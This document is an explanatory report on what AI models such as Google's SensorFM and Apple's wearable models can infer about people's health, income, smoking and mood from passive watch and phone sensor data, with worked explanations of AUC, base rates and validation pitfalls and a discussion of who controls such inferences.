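# What AI systems can infer about people from passive sensor data, and who controls it

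## Passive sensor data and how to read claims about it

Passive sensor data are recordings that a device makes in the background, without the person entering anything. A watch logs its wearer's pulse overnight, a phone tracks its location, and a Wi-Fi router's signal changes when someone walks across the room. Some of these sensors are wearables, worn on the body in a watch, ring, band or headset. Others are ambient, meaning that they sit in the surroundings and also record people who carry no device. *What’s the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* estimates that there are half a billion smartwatches with an optical pulse sensor, about one for every sixteen people.

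A pulse trace is useful to most people mainly for what a model can derive from it, for instance that the wearer probably has high blood pressure, or is the same person who appears unnamed in a second file. An inference is a statement of this kind, about something the data do not contain.

Much of the early research was called "digital phenotyping". Jain and colleagues introduced the term in 2015, according to *Innovative Digital Cognitive Behavioral Treatment for Insomnia Disorder in Adults (dCBT-i)*, and psychiatrists adopted it. In *New dimensions and new tools to realize the potential of RDoC*, Torous, Onnela and Keshavan (2017) imagined a patient with agoraphobia whose phone's GPS shows which shops she avoids, while a wearable detects her racing heart. Their version included surveys that patients answer on the phone, so it covered more than passive data. They also warned that being able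 to capture such data does not make it clinically valid, or even useful.

### What the sensors measure

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes. Software uses the readings to derive step counts, posture and gait. When the readings stop changing, it guesses that the wearer is asleep or has taken the watch off.

The optical pulse sensor (photoplethysmography) uses an LED to shine light into the skin and a photodetector to measure how much comes back. Blood absorbs light, so each heartbeat slightly dims the reflection. Most watches use green light because vessels near the surface reflect it readily and deeper blood flow disturbs it less, as *Past, Present, and Future of Multisensory Wearable Technology* explains. The spacing of the dips gives the heart rate and its variability, and breathing can cause a slower variation in the same signal. Measuring blood oxygen and blood pressure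 requires more complex algorithms, according to *Optical Biosensors*.

Skin conductance measures how well the skin carries a tiny electric current. Sweat raises it, and the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for exertion or danger, drives the sweat glands. The reading therefore tracks arousal but not its cause, so an argument and a climb up a flight of stairs can produce similar readings. Skin temperature has a similar weakness, because it changes with bedding as well as with the body clock.

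Phones also have a microphone and a GPS receiver, which works out its position from satellite signals. A few weeks of positions are enough to show where someone sleeps and works. The microphone picks up words, pitch, pace and pauses, and a model can use the last three without transcribing the words.

Radar and Wi-Fi sensing are the ambient cases. A radar unit sends out radio waves and analyses the reflections in enough detail to detect a chest rising and falling. Wi-Fi sensing needs no dedicated transmitter because routers and nearby devices already exchange radio signals all day. Each receiver has to estimate how the room has weakened and delayed a signal in order to decode it. A moving body changes those estimates, and a model can learn the pattern of the changes.

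### One night, from pulse to prediction

*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) documents the full path from sensor to model for SensorFM, Google's model for Fitbit and Pixel watches. If someone wears one of these watches for eight hours of sleep, an algorithm extracts a heart rate from the optical signal every second, producing 28,800 readings. The system then reduces all the sensor data to 34 features per minute, including average heart rate, several measures of the variation between beats, skin temperature, conductance and movement. It does not keep the raw signal, to save battery and storage, so at most 16,320 numbers (480 minutes × 34 features) remain from the night.

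Some of those numbers are already inferences. Four of the 34 features give the seconds per minute that the wearer spent awake or in light, deep or REM sleep. No sensor measures sleep stages, so a separate model estimates them from movement and pulse. This works because heart rate and breathing change from stage to stage.

The features next go into a foundation model, which developers train once on a large body of unlabelled data and then adapt to many tasks. SensorFM cuts each feature into 20-minute pieces, so the night becomes 816 pieces. During training, the researchers hid a large share of the pieces and adjusted the model until it could fill the gaps from the rest. The training data didn't include labels for age or illness. But to fill in a missing stretch of pulse from the movement and temperature around it, the model had to learn something about how bodies and routines differ, and it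 retains this after training. Its largest version turns each piece into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. One night provides little evidence about a person, so the researchers took the average and spread of these lists over all of a person's recorded days and compressed the result to 50 numbers.

Only the last step involves a trait. The researchers took people whose answer they knew, from a blood test or a questionnaire, and fitted one weight to each of the 50 numbers. The sum is

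*s* = *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₅₀*z*₅₀

where the *z*'s are the person's 50 numbers, the *w*'s the weights and *b* a constant. For a quantity such as age, *s* is the prediction. For a yes-or-no trait, the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1. A new trait thus costs 51 fitted numbers and a group of volunteers with known answers. The wearer supplies nothing new, and need not know that anyone has added a trait to the list.

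Apple (2025) describes a narrower product with a similar design. The hypertension feature on its watch records 60-second segments of pulse signal about every two hours while the wearer sits still. A feature extractor, which Apple trained without any blood pressure data, condenses each segment, and simple linear models turn the result into a risk score. The software excludes scores from sleep, averages the rest over 30 days and sends an alert if the average passes a threshold. Apple's feature preserves the shape of individual heartbeats, which SensorFM loses, but it samples only brief periods instead of covering the whole day as SensorFM does.

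### What a score is worth

Models are built to infer health, mood, identity or intent, and the way to check the answer differs for each. Health predictions can often be checked against a blood pressure cuff or a blood test. Mood predictions are usually checked against a questionnaire, and mood can change within hours. Narayanswamy and colleagues caution that modeling differences across a population is distinct from forecasting changes within a person. Identity has an exact answer, but how hard it is to find depends on the candidate set, the group of people among whom a system must pick the right one. Intent, meaning what someone is about to do or choose, can be checked only after the person acts, and people may change their minds before then.

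Researchers who predict a quantity such as age usually report the correlation, *r*, between predicted and true values. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, so an *r* of 0.45 leaves about four fifths unexplained. A model that overestimated everyone's age by exactly ten years would still have an *r* of 1, so the average error should be reported too.

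Studies that infer a yes-or-no trait usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model scores a random person with the trait above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures how well the model ranks people, but to act on the ranking someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the model flags a person. That choice determines the model's sensitivity (the share of people with the trait whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people without the trait whom it does not flag). A higher threshold raises specificity and lowers sensitivity.

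A flagged person would want to know how likely the flag is to be right. Neither figure shows this, because it depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. Suppose a test with 70% sensitivity and 65% specificity is given to 10,000 people, 10% of whom have some condition. Under the textbook assumptions that scores are bell-shaped and equally spread in both groups, the test has an AUC of about 0.74.

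| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Do not have it | 3,150 | 5,850 | 9,000 |
| Total | 3,850 | 6,150 | 10,000 |

Of the 3,850 flagged people, 700 (18%) have the condition. With the same test, that share would be about 2% if only 1% of the population had the condition, and two-thirds if half did. The AUC would be the same in all three populations.

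The table also shows why accuracy alone is misleading. The test classifies 6,550 people correctly, or 65.5%, while a test that declares everyone healthy would be right 90% of the time but find none of the people with the condition. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) makes the general point for privacy research that some sensitive traits are easy to guess from population frequencies alone, so researchers should count only how much the data improve on that guess.

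In Apple's validation study, its smartwatch hypertension alert had a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%, because Apple chose a threshold that keeps false alarms rare. Researchers in Utah and Pennsylvania applied such error rates to US survey data. According to University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026), an alert raises the probability of hypertension from 14% to 47% in adults under 30, and from 45% to 81% in those aged 60 or over. The absence of an alert lowers it to 10% in the younger group and only to 34% in the older group. These figures assume that Apple's overall error rates apply equally to every age group. Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60, so the true contrast between young and old may be smaller.

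An 18% hit rate is nearly worthless for a diagnosis but can be useful to an advertiser. Suppose an advertisement costs ten cents per person. Showing it to all 10,000 people costs $1,000 and reaches 1,000 people with the condition, at a dollar each. Showing it only to the flagged group costs $385 and reaches 700 people with the condition, at 55 cents each. The score nearly halves the cost of reaching each person with the condition, even though 3,150 of the people it flags don't have it.

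An insurer can gain in the same way. If the condition adds $5,000 a year to a person's costs, the expected extra cost is $909 for someone in the flagged group and $244 for someone outside it. An insurer that charges those amounts breaks even across the population and can undercut a rival that charges everyone $500. Yet 3,150 healthy people pay a surcharge for a condition they do not have, and none of them can tell from the bill that they were wrongly flagged. Whether a weak inference does harm therefore depends less on its AUC than on how the flag is used and who bears the consequences of the mistakes.

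### How far a claim carries

This arithmetic assumes that the sensitivity and specificity hold for the people the model scores. Published claims vary a good deal in how well they support that assumption.

The weakest kind of claim is a correlation in a group. *Twenty-four-hour Skin Temperature Rhythms in Young People With Emerging Mood Disorders* compares 306 young patients with 48 healthy controls. Skin temperature averaged 29.9 °C over the day in the patients and 31.0 °C in the controls, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But if the reported margins are standard errors, as the group sizes suggest, individuals within each group vary by about 1.7 °C, more than the gap between the groups. If both distributions are bell-shaped, a cut-off halfway between the averages would correctly sort only about 62% of each group. The patients also had a higher body-mass index, and the comparison adjusted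 only for sex and age, so part of the gap may be unrelated to mood.

A prediction about one person requires much more separation between the groups. The standard measure is Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread within the groups. For the skin temperatures, it is roughly 0.6. Loth, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) report in *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery* that 80% sensitivity together with 80% specificity requires a *d* of 1.66. Even then, 40% of people with the condition fall within one standard deviation of the healthy average. More than 95% of the autism studies they examined left "on average" out of the summary of their findings, which turned a statement about a group into one about each of its members.

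The strongest claim is that a prediction holds for new people, devices and places, and a poorly chosen test can make a model look much better at this than it is. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) give a small example in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed does not separate the sick from the healthy. But if a researcher records each person ten times and shuffles all forty records into training and test sets, the model reaches 100% accuracy, because it can identify each person by their speed and match them to the diagnosis in the training data.

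The effect is large in real data too. On phone recordings of 30 people doing six everyday activities, the shuffled test gave an error of about 2%. When the researchers kept each person's records on one side of the split, the error was 27% with two people and still 7 to 9% with thirty. Almost half of the studies in their review, which covered clinical predictions from phones and wearables, had used the shuffled test. Testing on new people does not remove every leak, because in a small dataset the developers have seen everyone's data and can tune the model to it. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* concedes this point to a critic of the paper.

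Few studies go further and test on new devices or in new places. Narayanswamy and colleagues tested SensorFM on people whose labels the predictor had not used, but all of them wore Fitbit or Pixel watches, and the researchers do not promise that the results transfer to other makes. Apple recruited 2,229 new people for its validation, but the published rates come from the 1,863 who supplied enough usable data. Those rates therefore describe fairly diligent wearers of one brand of watch.

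### Four powers

Control over inferences consists of the power to collect data, to infer traits from them, to use the inferences (including deciding who sees them), and to delete. One party may hold all four powers, but they are often split among several. In a workplace wellness scheme, the employer might decide who wears a watch, the manufacturer might compute the scores, an insurer might use them to set premiums, and a cloud provider might hold the backups.

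People usually consent to the collection of their data, but the privacy risk comes from what can be inferred from it. *CLOAK* (2025), a method for disguising sensor data before they leave the user's device, assumes an "honest-but-curious" provider, which delivers the promised service but may also try to learn more about the user. A provider that receives motion data to count steps can also use them to estimate the user's age, height or weight, and the user has no way to notice. Keeping the raw signal on the device offers only limited protection. In *NeuroPriv*, Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026) studied headsets that record the brain's electrical activity and transmit only compact features, meant to distinguish rest from mental arithmetic. Those features also revealed the wearer's age, gender and identity.

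Erasing a recording does not by itself erase the embedding or scores a company has already computed from it, and a buyer may hold copies. Legal protection depends instead on whether the data identify someone. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union's data protection regulation lets people withdraw their consent and covers records that carry a code in place of a name, but not truly anonymous ones. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, stops applying sooner. Once an organisation has removed the listed identifiers from health data, HIPAA no longer regulates what anyone infers from the data.

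## Google's SensorFM and what a wrist sensor reveals about health

Google trained SensorFM on data from five million people who wore Fitbit and Pixel watches in more than 100 countries. It sampled up to ten weeks of data from each person between September 2024 and September 2025. According to Narayanswamy and colleagues' May 2026 paper, the wearers had agreed to the use of their de-identified data for research and for developing new health and wellness products. As the paper describes it, that consent states the purpose of the data use but does not list the traits a model might infer.

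In *SensorFM*, Google's own summary, Liu and McDuff (2026) put the total at over two billion hours, or "more than a trillion minutes". Two billion hours is only 120 billion minutes, so the trillion figure makes sense only if each minute is counted several times, perhaps once for each of the 34 features. Even two billion hours is 50 times the amount of data used for Google's previous model of this kind.

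### Learning by filling gaps

For each day of training data, the software picks one of three ways to hide part of the recording. It hides 80% of the 20-minute pieces at random, or all features for about half of the time, as if the wearer had taken the watch off, or half of the features throughout, as if some sensors had failed. The model guesses the hidden values, and training adjusts it to reduce the average squared error

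*L* = (1/*n*) Σ (*x̂* − *x*)²

where *x* is a hidden value, *x̂* the model's guess and *n* the number of hidden values. Watches also leave real gaps, for instance while they charge. The model treats these as hidden too, but the formula leaves them out because nobody knows the true values.

Google rescaled every feature to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a model that always guesses the average has an error of about 1. With 80% of the pieces hidden at random, SensorFM's error was 0.215, while drawing straight lines between the known values gave 0.854. A three-hour gap in all features at once was much harder to fill, with an error of 0.574. But when the researchers hid 20 of 26 features and left the other six, the error was only 0.236. The features evidently overlap a great deal, so withholding a few of them conceals little. (Many come from the same sensor, and the test hid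 features at random, so it does not show that the model could replace a whole sensor.)

The researchers trained models of four sizes, measured in parameters (the values that training can adjust), on data from four different numbers of people. The table gives the average AUC for each combination over the 20 yes-or-no traits they later tested.

| People in training data | 0.1 million parameters | 1 million | 7 million | 111 million |
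|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.664 | 0.687 | 0.690 | 0.634 |
| 50,000 | 0.663 | 0.681 | 0.712 | 0.692 |
| 500,000 | 0.663 | 0.681 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.663 | 0.682 | 0.716 | 0.752 |

The smallest model gained nothing from training on a thousand times more people, presumably because it was too small to learn more patterns. The largest model did worst of all when it learned from only 5,000 people. Its error in filling gaps for new people was 1.08, slightly worse than guessing the average, which suggests that it had memorised its training data. The researchers therefore recommend increasing model size and the number of people together. Along the diagonal of the table, where both increase, the AUC rises from 0.664 to 0.681, 0.710 and 0.752, with no sign of levelling off.

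The last column levels off, however, with the largest model's AUC rising by only 0.006 between half a million people and five million. Half a million users would have been nearly enough for a model of this size, and companies far smaller than Google have that many. From the smallest model to the largest, the whole improvement is 0.09 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Liu and McDuff call this a 9% gain, which is easy to misread.

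### What the watch adds to a short form

Google tested the finished model on data from 13,985 American Fitbit users in three other studies. One collected blood samples and medical histories (1,655 people), one covered sleep (6,377) and one covered mental health (5,953). The researchers fitted simple linear predictors for 35 traits, 20 of them yes-or-no and 15 numerical.

They also fitted two sets of predictors for comparison. The first used only age, sex, body-mass index and race, which a person could enter on a short form. The second used conventional daily statistics, such as the average and spread of each sensor feature. Here are the AUCs for twelve of the yes-or-no traits.

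| Trait | Share of people with it | Demographics only | Daily statistics | SensorFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work | 80.8% | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Smoking | 8.1% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Mental health medication | 11.4% | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Medicaid | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Hypertension | 23.6% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 8.6% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Insulin resistance | 32.2% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
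| Depression (questionnaire) | 29.2% | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Anxiety (questionnaire) | 24.3% | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 2.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Pre-diabetes | 11.1% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats) | 21.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

For the last three conditions, training on data from five million people added nothing to what the short form already provided. The small differences in either direction are noise. Only about 35 participants had cardiovascular disease, so each of the five test groups contained about seven of them.

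The watch adds most on questions a doctor could answer without it. Medicaid is the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, so predicting Medicaid coverage is close to predicting poverty. The paper does not explain why the sensor data reveals these traits so well, but some reasons are easy to guess. A job determines when people get up and move about, and the model receives the hour and day of the week along with the sensor data. Smoking tends to raise the resting heart rate. Some antidepressants alter heart rate and REM sleep, so SensorFM may be detecting the drug's effects, which could explain why it is better at identifying people who take mental health medication than people whose answers indicate depression.

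Of the quantities SensorFM estimated, age was the easiest. Its estimates correlated with true age at 0.92 and were off by 3.9 years on average. Its weight estimates were off by 9.5 kg. For scores on a depression questionnaire, the correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.30 from demographics. The sensor data revealed very little about blood chemistry. For triglycerides, a blood fat, the correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 from demographics alone.

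Demographics also predicted standard heart disease risk scores better than the watch data did, but the comparison was unfair because doctors calculate those scores partly from age and sex. SensorFM alone did better than demographics on 24 of the 31 traits for which the comparison makes sense.

Adding the true demographics to SensorFM's embedding raised the AUC for depression only from 0.726 to 0.730 and did not change the AUCs for work and Medicaid. The embedding already contains most of that information, so deleting age and sex from a user's profile would not hide them from anyone who has the embedding.

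The larger gaps in these results deserve more confidence than the small ones. The participants were volunteers who already owned a Fitbit, and 79% of them were white. The study with blood tests required at least three months of earlier data, with the watch worn on 75% of the days. The mental health study excluded people whose health severely restricted their movement. Google used five-fold cross-validation, fitting each predictor on four fifths of the people and testing it on the rest, in rotation. Both groups had come through the same recruitment and answered the same questions. Many of the labels are participants' own reports. Most of the authors work for Google, which makes the watches. A lead of 0.02 over demographics could easily disappear in another population, while a jump from 0.64 to 0.91 may well shrink but is unlikely to disappear altogether.

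### Why rare conditions score badly

The paper also reports F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged people who have the trait, with recall, another name for sensitivity. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and 1 is perfect. SensorFM's F1 was 0.88 for being in work, 0.42 for smoking, 0.30 for diabetes and 0.11 for cardiovascular disease. Its AUC for diabetes was respectable, so the low F1 looks like a contradiction. The cause is the low base rate, which lets false alarms outnumber correct flags. At an F1 of 0.11, a model that found half of the people with cardiovascular disease would be right about only 6% of those it flagged.

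Common traits have the opposite problem. If a share *p* of the population has a trait, flagging everyone gives an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). For employment, this gives 0.89, slightly higher than SensorFM's score, even though flagging everyone does not distinguish people who work from those who don't. For smoking, it gives only 0.15, so SensorFM's 0.42 is a real improvement. An F1 score is therefore best read alongside the score for flagging everyone.

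### Thirty thousand experiments without a specialist

Google next had AI agents build the predictors, in a setup the paper calls a classroom. Five agents worked on each trait, each running on a different version of Google's Gemini language model. Each agent wrote a short program that used the embeddings and demographics of people with known answers to predict the answers for others. The system ran and scored the program, and the agent then tried to improve it, for up to 20 rounds. In half the experiments, an agent that had stopped improving could study the other agents' programs. The agents wrote 30,516 programs in total, short of the maximum of 35,000 (35 traits, five ways of splitting the data, five agents, 20 rounds and two conditions) because some stopped early. The final test used people whose data was not used in the search.

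The agents' programs beat the simple linear predictors on 16 of the 20 yes-or-no traits and 12 of the 15 quantities. Most gains were small. The F1 score rose from 0.43 to 0.45 for smoking and from 0.42 to 0.43 for Medicaid. The largest gain on a yes-or-no trait was for persistent stress, from 0.72 to 0.79. But 65% of the participants met the study's definition of stress, so labeling everyone as stressed would also have scored 0.79. The best programs were mostly linear models that first condensed the embedding to 50 to 100 numbers, much as the researchers had done by hand.

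The agents found little that a specialist would have missed, but they made the specialist unnecessary. The paper's example prompt, for hypertension, describes the embeddings as uninterpretable and supplies data from 1,220 people for the agents to learn from. Nobody involved had to know how high blood pressure affects a pulse. More capable language models also wrote better programs on average, so this step should keep getting cheaper and better.

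The main constraint is now getting people's answers about the trait to be predicted. With very few labelled people, demographics predicted many traits better than SensorFM's embedding did, and the embedding did better only as the number grew. But the number required is modest. About 1,500 people answered the question about smoking, and only about 120 of them smoked. A company that keeps embeddings of millions of customers could survey a few thousand of them about a new trait, have agents write the predictor, and score everyone else. So far, Google has tried feeding SensorFM's scores to an experimental health assistant.

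### Apple's models

Apple has built a comparable model from less detailed data. Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, used 2.5 billion hours of records from 161,855 volunteers in the Apple Heart and Movement Study. Their model takes 27 hourly quantities that Apple's devices have already computed, such as steps, walking speed, resting heart rate and estimated fitness, but not the pulse signal itself. It condenses one week of these values into an embedding.

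Apple's training method is also different. The researchers took two weeks from the same person and trained the model to give them similar embeddings, while keeping them apart from other people's. For person *i*, with embeddings *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ for the two weeks, the model minimises

−log [ exp(sim(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ)/τ) ]

where sim measures how similar two embeddings are, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over everyone in the batch. The fraction is close to 1 when the model can pick out a person's second week from the crowd. This is called contrastive learning, and here it amounts to training a model to recognise people by their habits. Information about health comes along as a by-product, because health is one of the things that distinguish people.

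Erturk and colleagues also tried Google's approach of reconstructing hidden data, but it did worse, estimating age with an average error of 6.4 years, compared with about 4 years for the same type of network with contrastive training. They suspect that reconstruction trains a model to focus on what the watch records most often, such as energy burned, rather than on rare but informative measurements such as fitness. *Stanford Sleep Bench* (2025), which compared training methods on 17,467 overnight recordings from a sleep clinic, also found contrastive learning best for predicting disease and death. SensorFM's success therefore shows that reconstruction works well with dense data from a great many people, but not that it is the best method.

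Apple tested its model on 57 tasks, 47 of which concerned medical history and medication. The baseline was stronger than Google's short form, with age, sex and body-mass index as well as the average and spread of all 27 quantities. The researchers also compared the model with an earlier Apple model that analyses the raw pulse signal, and tested the two combined.

| Trait (AUC) | Baseline | Behaviour model | Pulse model | Both |
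|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.921 |
| Smoking | 0.777 | 0.843 | 0.859 | 0.881 |
| Heart failure | 0.824 | 0.858 | 0.865 | 0.889 |
| Diabetes (medical history) | 0.814 | 0.826 | 0.866 | 0.872 |
| Depression (medical history) | 0.728 | 0.764 | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| Cancer | 0.805 | 0.792 | 0.804 | 0.800 |
| Artery disease | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.872 |

Smoking again stands out, with nearly the same AUC as in Google's study, although the two companies used different watches, volunteers and training methods. That agreement is better evidence than either result alone. The last two rows also match Google's finding that, for some illnesses that become common with age, the foundation model contributes little to a high AUC. Heart failure is an exception. Among participants over 47, the combined model still had an AUC of 0.884, so its performance did not come only from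 separating older people from younger ones.

The two Apple models complement each other because the watch records the pulse signal only a few times a day but counts steps and estimates heart rate far more often. The behaviour model accounted for 59% of the variation in sleep duration, and the pulse model accounted for 11%.

The pregnancy result is based on 430 pregnancies. The researchers labelled each week from nine months before the birth until one month after it as positive, and tested whether the model could distinguish these weeks from others. The AUC of 0.921 is the highest in the table, but only about 1% of the weeks were positive. If a company set the threshold to flag 5% of the other weeks, and the scores for both groups of weeks followed bell curves of equal width, the model would catch about 64% of the positive weeks, and roughly one flag in nine would be correct. The combined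 model reached an AUC of 0.926 for white women but 0.713 for Black women, for whom the simple baseline did better, at 0.823. The data for Black women contained only about 50 positive weeks, which is too few to say how large the difference is, but enough to show that the average cannot be assumed to apply to every group.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Apple says the terms of the participants' consent prevent it from releasing the model or the code.

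### Step counts alone

Sharing only a step count might not prevent these inferences. Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, predict 21 health conditions from such data, which they call "inherently privacy-preserving".

StepFM was trained on data from about 14,000 participants in a US national health survey, who each wore a motion sensor on the wrist for a week. It learns to predict the next hour's step total from the steps in each hour and their minute-by-minute pattern. Its average AUC over the 21 conditions was 0.73, with 0.85 for diabetes, 0.83 for heart failure and stroke, and 0.66 for depression. With only one day of steps, the average was 0.69. A logistic regression on 99 hand-made statistics averaged 0.71, so the foundation model was not essential.

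Comparing the diabetes figure of 0.85 with SensorFM's 0.76 is misleading, because a national survey includes many more old and frail people than a study of Fitbit owners, and old people walk less and have more diabetes. Wu and colleagues did not test a predictor that used only age and sex, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.85 comes from steps as a sign of disease rather than of age. The difference may not matter to someone who wants to sort strangers by health, since a step count that indicates age also indicates something about the risk of diabetes.

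StepFM transferred only moderately well to an older round of the survey, in which 7,455 people wore the sensor at the waist. The average for the conditions the two rounds share fell from 0.73 to 0.68, even though the researchers fitted new predictors to the older data. They also tested StepFM on Fitbit data from 44 people in Switzerland and on data from another brand of watch worn by 72 people in Britain, but those groups are too small to show much about how well it transfers.

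### The sleep laboratory as a yardstick

Watches measure the body crudely, but recordings from sleep laboratories suggest what better sensors might add. Polysomnography, the overnight test done there, uses electrodes and belts to record brain waves, heart activity, breathing and movement. In *SleepFM*, Thapa, He and colleagues (2024) trained a foundation model on such recordings from over 14,000 people. A simple predictor using the model's embeddings detected disordered breathing during sleep with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for a neural network trained for that task alone.

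Its successor, SleepFM-2, predicts illnesses that people have not yet developed. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) draws on 282,511 nights. From one night plus age, sex and body-mass index, the model predicted 188 future conditions with a C-index of at least 0.75. The C-index resembles the AUC but accounts for time. It is the chance that, of two people, the one who falls ill sooner had the higher score. The result held in two separate test groups, one of them from a health system that had contributed no training data, which is a harder test than SensorFM or Apple's model passed. But age alone predicts many illnesses, so the figure of 188 does not measure what the night's recording contributes.

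SleepFM-2 also works on data from a motion sensor. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, it predicted disease about as well as models trained on motion data from the start. Training on laboratory recordings can thus help a model learn more from a much cheaper sensor's data, even years after the data were recorded.

### What a regulator has cleared

Most of these scores are research results, but Apple's hypertension alert is a product, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in September 2025. The sensitivity and specificity from its validation study correspond to an AUC of about 0.80, if the scores of people with and without hypertension follow bell curves of equal spread. SensorFM's AUC for hypertension was 0.79, compared with 0.76 for demographics alone. The studies defined hypertension differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the cleared product does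 not appear to distinguish people with hypertension from those without it much better than the research model does.

Apple's alert differs in that Apple tested it on newly recruited people and told users what it can miss. The agency could demand evidence because Apple offers the alert to wearers for a medical purpose. A company that scores its customers for smoking or low income, and uses the scores only for its own marketing, needs no such clearance because it is not offering anyone a medical device.

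## Depression, stress and emotion from phones and watches

People with depression tend to move about less and stay at home more, so a phone's GPS might reveal who is depressed. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this on two groups who used the same mood-tracking app, 57 students on a single campus and 5,262 people from across the United States. Users answered short questions over two weeks, and the app calculated a depression score from their answers. The models had to distinguish people with at least mild symptoms from people with none.

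The inputs summarised each person's movements. One of them was location entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of time spent at place *k*. Someone who divides the day equally between two places has an entropy of 0.69, and someone who spends 95% of it at one of them has 0.20. Students with symptoms had lower entropy and changed places less often.

The AUC was 0.82 among the students and 0.57 in the national sample, where age, gender and other demographic data alone gave 0.59. If scores for people with and without symptoms follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between them would correctly classify about 74% of each group on the campus but only 55% nationally. The sample of 57 students is small, but if half of them had symptoms, chance differences in who took part would typically shift an AUC of 0.82 by no more than about 0.11 in either direction, too little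 to explain the gap.

Müller and colleagues fitted a new model to each sample, so the poor results can't be explained by rules from one campus failing elsewhere. Movement patterns contained little information about depression in a mixed population. The team also fitted separate models for narrower groups, such as women aged 16 to 25, and these had AUCs from 0.35 to 0.65, with an average of 0.52. Predictions did not improve when they grouped people by how they moved or kept only those with the most GPS records.

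Movement is linked to depression, but weakly. *Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction* (Terhorst, Messner and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of −0.25 between distance travelled and severity of depression, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. It also cites a meta-analysis of wearables that found an average accuracy of 0.89 for detecting depression. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with such weak links unless many of the models fit their own samples too closely.

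### Old detectors, new students

In *GLOBEM* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues tested nine depression detectors from earlier papers. They collected four datasets of phone and wearable data from 534 undergraduates at two American universities, in ten-week rounds in 2018 and 2019. They then rebuilt the detectors and measured their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

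Four of the nine had published results for tracking depression from week to week, scoring between 0.62 and 0.81 on this measure or a similar one. When Xu and colleagues trained them on the new datasets and tested them on students left out of the training, they scored between 0.505 and 0.516. When they trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, the scores fell to between 0.49 and 0.504.

The best of the nine detectors had an AUC of 0.541 on an unseen dataset. Xu and colleagues also tried eight general techniques for making models robust to new settings, most of them developed for images or text, and the best reached 0.523. Their own method reached 0.575. They trained it to detect depression and, at the same time, to put shuffled segments of a student's recent weeks back in order, which forced it to learn how one day leads to the next. They consider its AUC far too low for practical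 use.

Missing inputs explain part of the decline, because some of the original detectors used Bluetooth, call or message data that not all four datasets included. But some detectors whose inputs were all available did just as badly.

Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, pooled data from a study that followed 61 people with schizophrenia or related disorders for up to a year and one that followed 48 university students for ten weeks. Only the questions about sleep quality and stress were similar enough to combine, so the results do not cover depression itself. The researchers tried 432 combinations of model settings. For stress among the patients, 20% of the combinations did significantly better than guessing the average answer when the training data came from both studies, compared with 6% when they came from the patients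 alone. Pooling therefore made it easier to find a working model, but the lowest errors were about the same with or without it. The training data always included other people from the same study as the person being predicted, so Adler and colleagues did not test a model on a completely new study.

### Why the models do not transfer

Part of the problem is that the same behaviour can mean different things for different people. Students on one campus share a timetable, so someone who stops leaving their room stands out. Müller and colleagues point out that a distance that is short for a 22-year-old in a city may be long for a 78-year-old in the country. Even student populations differ enough that, in the GLOBEM data, a very small model trained on 50 students could identify with 97% accuracy which of the four datasets a new student came from.

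Different phones and apps can produce different data from the same behaviour. Adler and colleagues had bedtimes for the patients in one study but had to estimate the students' sleep in the other from when their phones were locked. Every type of feature they compared except distance travelled differed significantly between the two studies. A model cannot separate differences caused by the people from those caused by the software.

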